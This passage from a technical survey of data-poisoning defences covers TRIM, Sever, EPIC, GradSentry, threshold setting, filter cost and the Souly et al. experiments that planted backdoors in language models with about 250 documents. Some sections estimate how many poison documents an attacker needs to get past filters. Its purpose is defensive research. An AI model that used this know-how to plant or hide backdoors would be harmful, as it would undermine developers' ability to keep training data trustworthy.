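Loss alone is a much cheaper score. If a model fits most of the data well, the examples it fits badly are suspect. The difficulty is that the poison has already affected the model that computes the losses. Jagielski and colleagues deal with this in TRIM, a defence for linear regression, by going back and forth between fitting the model and choosing the data:

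1. Estimate how many of the examples are clean, and call this number n.
2. Pick n examples at random and fit the model to them.
3. Compute the loss of every example in the full dataset under this model, including those left out.
4. Keep the n examples with the smallest loss and refit the model to them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops falling.

An example that TRIM leaves out in one round can return in the next, so a bad initial choice needn't be permanent. In the earlier example, with the points 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average as the model and n = 3, TRIM might start with 2, 3 and 10, whose average is 5. The four points are 4, 3, 2 and 5 away from that average, so the next round keeps 1, 2 and 3. The average becomes 2, and the selection no longer changes.

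TRIM keeps the poison if n = 4 and has to discard a clean point if n = 2. With n = 2 it can also keep the poison. If it starts with 3 and 10, their average is 6.5 and they are the two points closest to it, so TRIM stops there. Several random starts would help, because the pair 1 and 2 has a far lower loss.

TRIM needs an estimate of how many examples are poisoned because some examples will have the highest loss even in clean data. The average loss on the remaining examples isn't enough to determine how many to discard, since discarding more of the worst-fitting examples nearly always lowers it. The usual remedy is to choose the number that gives the best performance on held-out data, but this requires held-out data without poison.

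Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. They added between 4 and 20 poison examples for every 100 clean ones. With TRIM, the mean squared error was always at most 1% higher than that of a model trained on clean data. On house prices, their attack multiplied the error of one undefended model by 60. RANSAC, an older method that repeatedly fits models to random samples, left the error at nearly five times its normal level. Huber regression, which limits the penalty for large errors, made the error more than three times worse than with no defence.

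They also proved a bound for the model fitted to the best possible choice of n examples. With 20 poison examples per 100 clean ones, that model's mean squared error on most of the clean data is at most 1.25 times the original training loss. But TRIM may stop at a worse choice, as in the example above, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for its output.

These tests ran TRIM with the correct figure for the amount of poison. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) point out that a real defender wouldn't know this figure, and they measured the effect of a wrong guess. With 4% poison, the test error increased both when they guessed too low, which left poison in, and when they guessed too high, which removed useful data. Their version, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of guesses and tracks the training loss. The loss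 drops steeply while poison remains and then levels off, and iTrim uses the first guess that lowers the loss by less than a small threshold.

In tests on 26 datasets, iTrim did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14% poison. On the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the typical error of seven kinds of model from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51. But the error of Huber regression, one of the seven, rose only from 8.40 to 8.46 without any filter. The attack simply moved correct values to the opposite end of the allowed range, and the levelling-off that iTrim relies on may be much less clear when the poison fits the model better.

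### Sever

Coordinated poison can fit the model very well, because the model has learned from it. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, observe that such examples often have a lower loss than the clean data. They used an artificial two-class task to show the damage. A filter that removed high-loss examples left an error above 30% once the attacker had added 1.5% poison, when the error on clean data was 5.8%. Their own defence, Sever, looks for examples whose gradients pull hard in a shared direction. It works with almost any base learner, meaning the ordinary training algorithm that a defence wraps:

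1. Train the model on all the data with the base learner.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each example i, at the trained weights.
3. Subtract the average gradient ḡ from each of them.
4. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients spread out most (the top singular vector).
5. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores.
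7. Retrain on the rest, and repeat from step 2.

The scoring formula is the one Tran and colleagues used for spectral signatures, with gradients in place of representations, but poison is expected to stand out for a different reason. When training has finished, the gradients of all the examples add up to roughly zero, because otherwise a further step would still reduce the average loss. If poison is holding the weights away from where the clean data would put them, the clean examples must be pulling one way and the poison the other, with equal total force. For example, if 95 clean examples pull with an average force of 1, then 5 poison examples must pull back with an average force of 19. Squaring these forces gives the poison examples scores of around 361, compared with about 1 for a typical clean example.

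Measuring along v also avoids the problem that plain distances have with many features, because small components in thousands of other directions don't affect the score. Diakonikolas and colleagues compared Sever with a method that uses the distance from the average gradient, which did worse than Sever.

Suppose a fraction ε of the training data is arbitrary, and the variance of the clean examples' gradients in any direction is at most σ², whatever the model's weights. Suppose also that there are enough clean examples for their average gradient to be close to that of the population they come from. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns weights at which the gradient of the loss on the clean population is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus a small allowance for the base learner's inaccuracy. If the loss is convex, the average loss at these weights is also close to the lowest possible.

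Unlike the error of most simple methods, the bound doesn't grow with the number of features, but quartering the poison fraction only halves it. The defender also can't verify the assumption about the clean gradients, because they see only the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Clean data with a few unusual but legitimate groups could have a large σ. The guarantee is weaker for a neural network, since a small gradient doesn't ensure a low loss.

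The proof for Sever shows that each round removes, on average, at least as many bad examples as good ones, and that any poison left at the end has little effect on the average gradient. It does not show that Sever finds the poison, so a defender could use it to support a claim about a model's ordinary accuracy, but not a claim that the dataset is clean. The guarantee also gives little protection to a single target input, because getting one input wrong hardly affects the average loss.

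The version with the guarantee draws its threshold at random between zero and the highest score and continues until the scores are small enough relative to σ. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the data in each of a fixed number of rounds. They tested it on emails from the Enron corpus, with 5,116 features and two classes, and on a regression task from drug design with 410 features.

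| Task | Measure | Clean data | With poison, Sever | With poison, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam, 1% outliers | Test error | 3% | 7.4% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| Drug design, 10% outliers | Mean squared error | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |

The spam figures show each method's error under the setting that hurt it most, out of 96 settings of an attack by Koh and colleagues. Sever's error was about half that of the best alternative, but still more than twice its normal level. On drug design, Sever's lead over the best alternative was small. Most of the other filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly good data, so poison made up a larger share of what remained.

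With 3% outliers in the spam data, Sever's worst error was 13.5%, because of a weakness in the hinge loss. An example that the model classifies correctly by a large enough margin has zero loss and therefore zero gradient, so Sever couldn't detect some of the poison at first. After Sever removed the poison it could detect and retrained the model, the model began to misclassify the rest, which then affected the weights. Two rounds weren't enough for 6 of the 48 attacks examined. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six. The researchers added that round after seeing the failures, and a defender without a clean test set might not know that it was needed.

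The experiments also used the true poison fraction to decide how many examples to remove, as the TRIM tests did, and they used clean data to choose the strength of regularization. A defender would therefore probably get worse results in practice.

### EPIC and isolated gradients

Sever looks for poisoned examples that push the model in the same direction. A targeted attack on a neural network may work differently. In the attacks that *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* addresses, the attacker chooses a target image, such as a particular photograph of a dog that the attacker wants the model to classify as a cat. The attacker then makes barely visible changes to some cat photographs so that their gradients resemble the gradient the dog photograph would have if it were labelled "cat". Training on these altered photographs makes the model more likely to classify the dog as a cat, even though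 every label is correct.

According to the paper, few of the altered images matter when the network trains from scratch. In one dataset with 500 altered images, about 8% were responsible for the attack's success, and the attack failed without them. Small changes to most photographs can't make their gradients match the target's closely enough. Matching is much easier when the defender takes an existing network and trains only its last layer, and about 90% of the altered images were effective in that case.

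The effective images tend to have unusual gradients early in training. They have moved away from the rest of their class, but each started from a different photograph, so they don't resemble one another either. They don't have particularly high losses, and filtering by loss removed mostly clean images. The defence, called EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), therefore removes examples with isolated gradients while training goes on:

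1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs, or passes through the data. (These figures apply to training from scratch.)
2. Compute every example's gradient. To save time, EPIC uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer.
3. Within each class, choose a set of medoids, which are actual examples placed so that every other example has a medoid with a similar gradient. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
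4. Assign every example to the nearest medoid.
5. Drop each medoid that has no example assigned to it other than itself.
6. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 5 every few epochs.

For example, suppose gradients are single numbers and a class contains 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 5.0, 5.1 and 9.0. The best three medoids are 1.1, 9.0 and either 5.0 or 5.1. EPIC drops only 9.0, because it is the only medoid with no other gradients grouped around it. EPIC keeps 5.0 and 5.1, although they are far from the majority.

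The tests used the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the targeted attacks, the attacker poisoned 1% of the training images, and the success rate is the share of poisoned datasets for which the trained network gave the target the attacker's label. For the backdoor attack, the success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the network gave the attacker's label.

| Attack | How the defender trains | Success, no defence | Success, EPIC | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, EPIC |
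|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent (backdoor) | From scratch | 78.5% | 11.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Feature Collision | Last layer only | 40% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning the whole network | 80% | 0% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

EPIC stopped nearly all the targeted attacks, and did not reduce accuracy when the defender started from an existing network. When the defender trained from scratch, EPIC lowered accuracy by five or six percentage points, roughly doubling the error. Using fewer medoids makes the drop smaller. With medoids making up 10% of the data, accuracy under Gradient Matching was 92.5% and the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time. Spectral signatures achieved a similar accuracy, 93.0%, but let the attack succeed 10% of the time.

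EPIC and Sever rely on nearly opposite signs of poison. Sever looks for groups of poison examples with similar gradients, while EPIC keeps such groups because their members aren't isolated. A few isolated gradients, on the other hand, might not be enough to determine Sever's direction v. A defender who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect would therefore have reason to run both. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* acknowledges that poison with clustered gradients would evade EPIC. It argues that making such poison is computationally prohibitive if the attacker has to match the gradients throughout training. It leaves a less computationally demanding method, choosing suitable photographs to start from, to future work.

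### Gradients in language-model fine-tuning

*GradSentry* uses gradients in a third way, to find backdoor examples in the fine-tuning data of language models. It analyzes each example's gradient separately instead of comparing gradients between examples. A language model's weights form large matrices, so an example's gradient with respect to one of them is also a matrix. Singular value decomposition breaks this gradient down into simple patterns, each with a size called its singular value. GradSentry then calculates the spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the total size is spread over the patterns.

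If four patterns have shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.17. If each has 25%, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four patterns. In the GradSentry experiments, poisoned examples had higher entropy than clean ones, so their gradients spread over more patterns. The method uses the distribution of entropies in the dataset to set a threshold and removes the examples above it.

Since each example gets its score from its own gradient, adding copies of a poison example doesn't hide it among neighbours, as it can with EPIC. Copies could still affect the threshold and the trained model that produces the gradients. The link between poison and high entropy was observed in the tested attacks, but it isn't backed by an argument like Sever's for why harmful poison must pull hard on the weights, so an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor with low-entropy gradients. The experiments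 cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for the much larger datasets used in pre-training.

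## Choosing how much to remove and measuring what is lost

A suspicion score only ranks the examples. The defender still has to decide where to set the cutoff for removal, usually without knowing how many are poisoned, or whether any are.

### Four ways to set a threshold

The simplest rule removes a fixed share of each class, as Koh and colleagues assume. It requires no trusted data, but the share does not depend on the amount of poison, and an attacker can put all the poison in one class. Suppose two classes have 500 clean examples each and the attacker adds 30 poison examples to one. Poison is 3% of the dataset but 5.7% of that class. A 5% cut removes 26 of that class's 530 examples, so at least 4 poison examples stay however good the score is. The same cut removes 25 clean examples from the other class.

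A statistical cut-off depends on how the scores are distributed. For example, the defender might remove everything more than three standard deviations above the mean. But high-scoring poison raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which raises the cut-off. Suppose 100 clean scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 poison examples score 8. The combined scores have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the cut-off is 8.2 and no poison is removed. Poison changes the median and the typical distance from it much less. If the clean scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off based on those two numbers would be about 3.5 and would remove all ten poison examples.

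Some statistical cut-offs come with a guarantee. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) uses conformal methods, which turn scores into decisions with a provable limit on one type of error. Its theorem limits the share of poison the detector misses, but false alarms have to be measured separately.

With trusted data, the defender can set the threshold at a percentile of the trusted scores, as Paudice and colleagues did. This fixes the expected loss of clean examples in advance, but the estimate can be rough. Their spam experiments had 200 trusted emails across two classes, so the 99th percentile of each class depended on its one or two highest scores. The trusted set also has to be clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five defences that rely on trusted examples, whose performance collapsed when less than 1% of those examples were poisoned. A single poisoned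 image among 100 made one image detector worse than guessing. SAGE itself uses a small set of examples that someone has checked and labelled as clean or poisoned, so it can also use known poison as evidence.

If no trusted sample of the same data exists, the defender can calibrate on a different clean dataset. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) does this for one filter, choosing the threshold that flags 5% of Dolly, a public collection of instructions and answers. The same threshold may flag more or less than 5% of the clean examples in another dataset. TraceGuard, for instance, removed a much larger share of an unpoisoned corpus when the corpus mixed several sources.

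The last option is to estimate the poison fraction and remove that share of the data, or somewhat more. TRIM and spectral signatures both require this estimate, which defenders rarely have in practice. Paudice and colleagues add that a wrong estimate is especially harmful when the data has not been attacked. Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard to choose the share automatically because they think no preset share can suit every corpus.

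### When the guess is too high or too low

Even a perfect score cannot prevent errors if the defender misjudges how many examples to remove. If a dataset holds m poison examples and the defender removes r examples, at least m − r poison examples remain when r < m, and at least r − m clean examples are lost when r > m. With 200 poison examples among 10,000, removing 1% of the dataset leaves at least 100 poison examples, while removing 5% discards at least 300 clean ones. Real scores rank some clean examples above some poison, so removal usually discards clean examples and leaves poison behind.

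The damage from a guess that is too low depends mainly on how many poison examples are left. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), removing 99% of the poison still left 54 examples, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply. The filter removed more than 98% of the poison in most of the tests, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean data. But removing 99% of the poison leaves one harmless example if the attacker started with 100, and possibly enough for a working attack if the attacker started with 5,400.

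A guess that is too high is often less dangerous, because a large dataset can lose 1% of its clean examples at random with little effect. But a filter removes unusual examples rather than random ones, and those might be the only photographs of stop signs in snow. SAGE reports that defences in practice tend to throw out large amounts of clean data to catch the poison.

Removing more data doesn't always give a better model. On the handwritten digits, lowering the threshold of Paudice and colleagues' nearest-neighbour filter from the 99th percentile to the 90th raised the error from 3.9% to 4.4% on clean data, and from 7.0% to 7.9% under attack. The results under attack varied a lot between runs, so the second difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the stricter threshold helped.

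### 250 poison documents among 100 million

The problem changes when poison is extremely rare. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 99% of them with a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poison documents | about 247 | 2 or 3 |
| Clean documents | about 1 million | about 99 million |

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poison. At one minute per document, a reviewer would need around eight years of full-time work to check all the flagged documents. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.00025%, or one clean document in 400,000, for half of the flagged documents to be poison.

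The number of flagged documents isn't enough to tell whether an attack took place. A clean corpus of the same size would also produce about a million flags, and the count would vary by about 1,000 between clean corpora by chance. The 247 extra flags are too few to distinguish from that variation.

The defender can still delete every document the detector flags without reading any of them. This removes 1% of the corpus and leaves two or three poison documents. Whether that is few enough to stop the attack depends on how many poison documents it requires.

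### Where the figure of 250 comes from

The figure comes from 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained each of the four model sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They tested three amounts of poison and ran three random repetitions of each setting, training 72 models in total.

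Each poison document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish made of 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 poison documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. The attack with 100 documents may have failed only narrowly, because in runs with more poison documents, charts published by Anthropic show the two largest models starting to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 of them.

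The number of poisoned examples needed varies by attack. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. This attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the smallest dataset, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step). These results support the main finding that the count matters far more than the percentage, but they also show that 250 isn't a safe limit for other kinds of training.

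The study has several other limits:

- Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters.
- Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety training.
- The backdoors may not survive later training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the German backdoor on 2,000 examples of the correct behaviour, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. They did not test a full, realistic course of safety training.
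- Nobody tried to filter the documents. Hundreds of random tokens in a row should be easy to detect.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite training text, and Graf and colleagues passed several kinds of poison through this step. The rewriting removed the gibberish attack, but about two thirds of the poison that made false claims in ordinary prose kept its meaning.

### Whether the attacker can simply submit more

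If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, an attacker can get past a filter by submitting more of them. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) calculates how many more. If a filter removes a share p of the poison, an attacker who needs n documents to survive has to submit n/(1 − p). For 250 survivors, that means 2,500 documents against a filter that removes 90% of the poison and 25,000 against one that removes 99%. *TARE* concludes that filtering multiplies the attacker's work by a constant factor and is no barrier at the scale of the web.

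They assume that extra documents cost almost nothing. This assumption can be checked against Graf and colleagues' success rate of about 0.13% for comments on web pages. That rate already accounts for ordinary quality filters, so a poison filter would lower it further.

| Poison filter removes | Documents that must reach the filter | Pages the attacker must try |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 250 | 190,000 |
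| 90% | 2,500 | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 19 million |

Website operators have many more chances to notice 19 million attempts than 190,000. Graf and colleagues suggest that operators flag repetitive comments and limit how fast anyone can post, and that developers compare copies of the same page from different dates. Removing duplicate documents may not help much. In their tests it did not change how much poison survived, probably because each comment was on a different page.

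Adding poisoned documents can also take no extra effort. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the training set could make the page longer, and that the hard part is getting access at all. But needing many more examples is a real obstacle in a small, controlled dataset. If a fine-tuning attack needs 90 poisoned examples to survive a filter that removes 99% of them, a contractor would have to poison 9,000 examples, or 90% of a 10,000-example delivery.

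Xu and colleagues also assume that the filter treats each document roughly independently, so that the hundredth copy is as likely to get through as the first. The evidence on this is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that more poison can be harder to detect. When they raised the poison fraction to 10%, they had to compare each image with its 256th nearest neighbour instead of its 16th to keep detection accurate, because the poison examples had become one another's neighbours. With another score they tried, the ranking reversed, placing all the poison below the clean images.

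*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports the opposite for methods that inspect a trained model for signs of a backdoor. These methods generally detected more attacks at higher poison fractions. A filter that looks for recurring rare phrases should also work better, since a strange trigger is easier to spot when it appears in 25,000 documents than in 250.

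Another problem with treating 99% as each document's separate chance of being caught is that documents made from one template resemble each other, so a filter may catch all of them or none. A detector that completely stops 99 out of 100 attacks and misses the other one also catches 99% of poison on average, but in the example above it would leave either 0 documents or 250. Adding documents wouldn't help the attacker if the filter recognizes the template, and wouldn't be necessary if it doesn't.

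The argument is therefore strongest when the text comes from the open web, the wording varies and the filter's errors are scattered. Even where the argument holds only roughly, it is useful to describe a filter by how many times more poison the attacker has to supply. Xu and colleagues found no defence paper that reports this figure.

### Measuring the accuracy lost

Removing clean data can lower accuracy, and so can other parts of a defence, such as retraining. Researchers usually measure the loss as the poisoned model's accuracy before the defence minus its accuracy afterwards. Part of this loss may be one that the defence would cause in any model, although researchers often attribute it all to removing the attack.

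To separate the two, the researcher trains a second model as a control, with the same settings and random seed but with the original clean examples in place of the poison, and then applies the same defence. Xu and colleagues call the accuracy that this control model loses the "tare", after the container weight that a shopkeeper subtracts when weighing goods. Their audit covered repairs to trained models, such as further training or removing parts of a network, but not data filters.

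The main experiments used BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, with a small image trigger added to 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The software requires some poison, so the twins contained up to ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. These are some of the average losses over repeated runs, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Repair | Loss on the poisoned model | Loss on the never-poisoned twin |
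|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Fine-pruning (removing inactive parts, then fine-tuning) | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| SAU (unlearning the backdoor) | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU (unlearning the backdoor) | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| Average of seven repairs | 2.34 | 1.98 |

All seven repairs lowered the twin's accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 points. An eighth, ABL, lowered it by 33 points. The difference between the averages is 0.36 points, which might be due to the poison, but the uncertainty range includes zero.

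The poisoned models started 2.06 points below their twins and were 2.42 points below after the repairs. Comparing the repaired models therefore gives a difference of 2.42 points, while comparing the losses gives only 0.36. Xu and colleagues say they can't tell from the data how much of either figure is due to the removal, so it would be wrong to conclude that removing a backdoor does almost no harm. They recommend reporting the twin's loss alongside the usual figure without subtracting it.

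The starting point can even make a loss of accuracy look like a gain. For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, a setting kept the learning rate from falling during training, which left the models under-trained. Further training improved them, so the repair seemed to raise accuracy. For one of these attacks, WaNet, three repairs raised the accuracy of the never-poisoned twin by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the setting, the same repairs lowered it by 0.78 points. In two of the 48 defence papers they read in full, a claim of no accuracy loss depended on such results. None of the six papers behind the defences and the rating they examined included the control.

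The same control works for a data filter. The researcher filters the poisoned dataset and its clean counterpart with the same rule, trains a model on each, and compares them with models trained on the unfiltered versions. If the filter always removes 5% of each class, the clean comparison shows how much performance is lost when there is no poison to remove. This loss is more relevant than the loss on poisoned data for a defender who filters every incoming dataset and expects most of them to be clean.

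*Phantom Transfer* adds a second control, which removes 10% of the examples at random. If a filter that removes the same amount lowers accuracy more than random removal does, it is discarding especially valuable examples. If it reduces the attack's success no more than random removal does, it isn't finding the poison.

In practice, a defender with a suspect dataset has no clean version to compare it with. Xu and colleagues tried using an independently trained clean model of the same design as a substitute. For the four repairs with the most stable results, the estimates of the loss were off by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. That is accurate enough to detect a loss of several points, but not one as small as the 0.13 points lost to fine-tuning. For a data filter, the nearest substitute would be a trusted dataset of the same kind.

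### What a claim of "cleaned" data should report

A percentage of poison removed isn't enough to judge such a claim. The person making it should report:

- how many examples the filter removed, in total and from each class and source, because small classes can lose far more than the average;
- how they chose the threshold, and who checked any trusted data;
- the false positive rate on clean data of the same kind;
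- which attacks they tested, how many poison examples they inserted, and how many remained, with the percentage;
- the attack's success rate after retraining on the filtered data, over several runs, compared with no filter and with random removal of the same number of examples;
- the accuracy lost with and without poison in the data;
- how many times more poison an attacker would need to get the original number past the filter, and whether the tests confirmed this with larger amounts;
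- how much computation the filtering took, since new data will require more.

Most of these figures come from tests with planted poison. They measure how the filter performs against those attacks but can't establish how much unknown poison is left in the real dataset.

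## Counting the computation, once and at every update

The amount of computation a filter needs depends mainly on how many times it trains a model, because scoring examples with a finished model takes much less computation than training one. In a forward pass, a neural network turns an example into an output. Training also requires a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as much arithmetic. *DAiSy* (2026) and *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026), two papers about choosing data while a model trains, both use this ratio to estimate computation. Training on an example once therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and training on it for 100 epochs takes about as much as 300. Scoring every example once with the finished network adds about 0.3% to that.

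### The cost of each kind of score

The table gives the approximate work that each method adds to ordinary training on n examples.

| Method | Added work |
|---|---|
| Centroid and slab scores | Two passes over the features, no training |
| Nearest neighbours, exact search | n(n − 1)/2 comparisons between examples |
| Representation scores, public network | n forward passes |
| Representation scores, network trained on the suspect data | One training run and n forward passes |
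| TRIM | One fit per round |
| Sever | One training run, n gradients and one singular vector per round |
| RONI, applied to the full training set | n training runs |

RONI requires by far the most computation. If a dataset has 50,000 examples and each retraining takes 10 minutes, testing every example takes 500,000 minutes, or about 347 days on one machine. The tests are independent, so 347 machines could finish in about a day, but the total computation would be the same.

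Nelson and colleagues kept this computation small by using tiny training sets. They tested each candidate in five trials, which together processed only 205 training messages. Testing 50,000 candidates this way is equivalent to 205 passes over the whole dataset. This is practical for a spam filter that learns by counting words. But a neural network learns very little from 20 photographs, so each test would require a much larger training set.

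Nearest-neighbour scores require no training, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. A dataset of 50,000 examples has 1.25 billion pairs, which a modern graphics processor can handle easily. One of 100 million documents has 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, four million times as many. Defenders of large datasets therefore use approximate search, which follows links between similar examples instead of comparing every pair. TraceGuard switches to approximate search above 30,000 examples.

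Li, Xiao and colleagues timed TraceGuard on datasets of up to 591,753 image-text pairs. On the largest, computing the representations and initial scores took 79 to 107 minutes, depending on the network, and the later selection steps took another 111 to 128 minutes. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, or more slowly. At the same rate per pair, a dataset of 400 million pairs would take three months or more on the same hardware.

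### Testing groups instead of single examples

A defender who knows where the data came from can run RONI with far fewer retrainings. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, divide the data by provenance, or recorded origin, such as a sensor, a user account or a firmware version. They train the model with and without each group, and discard the group if the model does better without it. This takes one retraining per group instead of one per example. If the 50,000 examples come from 100 accounts, 100 retrainings of 10 minutes each take about 17 hours instead of 347 days.

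Testing examples in groups also makes poison easier to detect, because all the poison from one compromised sensor may have a large effect on accuracy even if a single poison example has no measurable effect.

With provenance records, the test can work even if the defender has no trusted data. The defender puts half of each group in the training set and half in an evaluation set, and leaves the suspect group out of both when measuring its effect. Baracaldo and colleagues used a small simulation to show why the suspect group must be left out of the evaluation set too. They added poison from one source to 200 legitimate points whose true class boundary was at 0. The model trained on everything put the boundary at 2.84, and the model trained without the poison put it at −0.20. But the better model scored worse on the evaluation set, 78% instead of 82%, because that set still contained mislabeled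 poison. When they removed the source's points from the evaluation set as well, the better model's accuracy rose to 93%, which exposed the source as poisoned.

The method reduces computation only if the attacker controls few groups. An attacker who opens thousands of accounts and submits one example from each forces the defender to retrain once per example again, and makes each group's effect as hard to measure as before. The method also assumes that the attacker can't forge the records. Because it relies on a drop in overall accuracy, it has the same weakness as RONI against backdoors and attacks on a single input.

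### Measured running times

For simple models, even repeated retraining can be fast. TRIM was the fastest defence tested in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, averaging 0.02 seconds on the house-price data. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) compared TRIM with Proda, another defence for linear regression. TRIM was faster on average, but Proda has a guaranteed upper limit on its running time, which could matter if an attacker can choose data that make TRIM slow.

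iTrim has to run TRIM several times because it doesn't know the poison fraction. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, it ran TRIM six times, with up to 20 fits in each run, so one cleaning could take 120 fits. This took an average of 1.6 minutes on about six processor cores. They call that negligible compared with the weeks or years it takes to collect the data. The same number of fits would take 20 hours for a model that takes 10 minutes to train.

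In *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues timed several defences on one desktop computer with a graphics card. Their own method describes each class as a mixture of clusters, and removes or revises a cluster if its examples fit better in other classes. The table shows some of their times in seconds. They used a linear classifier for the news posts and a neural network called ResNet-18 for the images.

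| Defence | What the time covers | News posts | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Training | not given | 497 | 835 |
| Nearest neighbours | Filtering | 3 | 2 | 283 |
| Mixture model | Filtering | 760 | 427 | 315 |
| Sever | Filtering | 49 | 1,122 | 1,722 |
| Differentially private training | Training | 7 | 1,809 | 2,763 |
| Vote among models trained on separate subsets | Training | not given | 837 | 2,265 |

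On the photographs, Sever took about twice as long as plain training, while the nearest-neighbour filter took about a third as long. On the news posts, Sever was fifteen times faster than the mixture model. A defender therefore can't use a test on text with a linear classifier to predict which filter will be fastest for a neural network.

The times for the first two filters on the photographs also omit the training of the network that supplied their features. That network was trained on the poisoned data, and the times are too short to include this step. A defender starting with no model would need 835 seconds to train the network, 283 seconds to run the nearest-neighbour filter and about 835 seconds to train again on the remaining data. The total, about 1,950 seconds, is more than twice the time plain training takes.

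The running time can also depend on the attack. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the mixture model took 133 seconds without poison and 942 seconds when every class contained poison, so a time estimate based on clean data would have been far too low.

Filtering with a separate, smaller model can take less computation than a second training run. *SCOUT* (2025), a filter for text data, trains a small probe model on part of the dataset, uses it to measure how strongly each word influences the predictions, and then discards the probe. The defender then fine-tunes the final model once on the filtered data. Filtering added 19% to 32% to the training time of three compact language models, with an average of 24%.

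Running time is a poor measure of electricity use. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) found no earlier work on the energy use of such defences. It states that researchers usually ignore the defences' computing load or report only the delay.

### Whether removing outliers scales

Researchers disagree about how serious this computational overhead is. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) lists five defences that remove data: RONI, tRONI, TRIM, Sever and the filters that Steinhardt and colleagues analysed. It marks all five as adding overhead and describes outlier removal as something that "scales poorly". Diakonikolas and colleagues, however, call Sever "highly scalable" because the only work it adds to the base learner is finding the top singular vector of a matrix.

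The two claims are compatible because Hong and colleagues' table records only whether a method adds any work, not how long that work takes. Sever and RONI therefore have the same mark. But if training takes 10 minutes and the dataset has 50,000 examples, two rounds of Sever add 20 minutes of training plus the calculation of the singular vectors, while RONI adds 347 days. Sever's added training time also grows only as fast as the training time itself, which is a reasonable meaning of "scalable".

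Finding the singular vector takes little computation for the models that Diakonikolas and colleagues tested but can take a lot for a neural network. The matrix of gradients has one row per example and one column per weight. In their spam task, with 4,137 emails and 5,116 features, it has about 21 million entries. For a network with 10 million weights and 50,000 training images, it would have 500 billion entries, or two terabytes at four bytes each. A program can find the singular vector without storing the whole matrix, but it then has to recompute the gradients several times. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that one filtering step takes more computation than one step of gradient descent, which is partly why Sever filters only after training has finished.

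Sever used two or three rounds in its spam tests and four for regression. It also has to train the initial model, so two rounds mean three training runs. The extra runs hardly matter for a model that trains in seconds, but if training takes a month, two extra months would rule Sever out for most developers.

### Private training as an alternative

Hong and colleagues propose keeping all the data and limiting its influence with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training in two ways:

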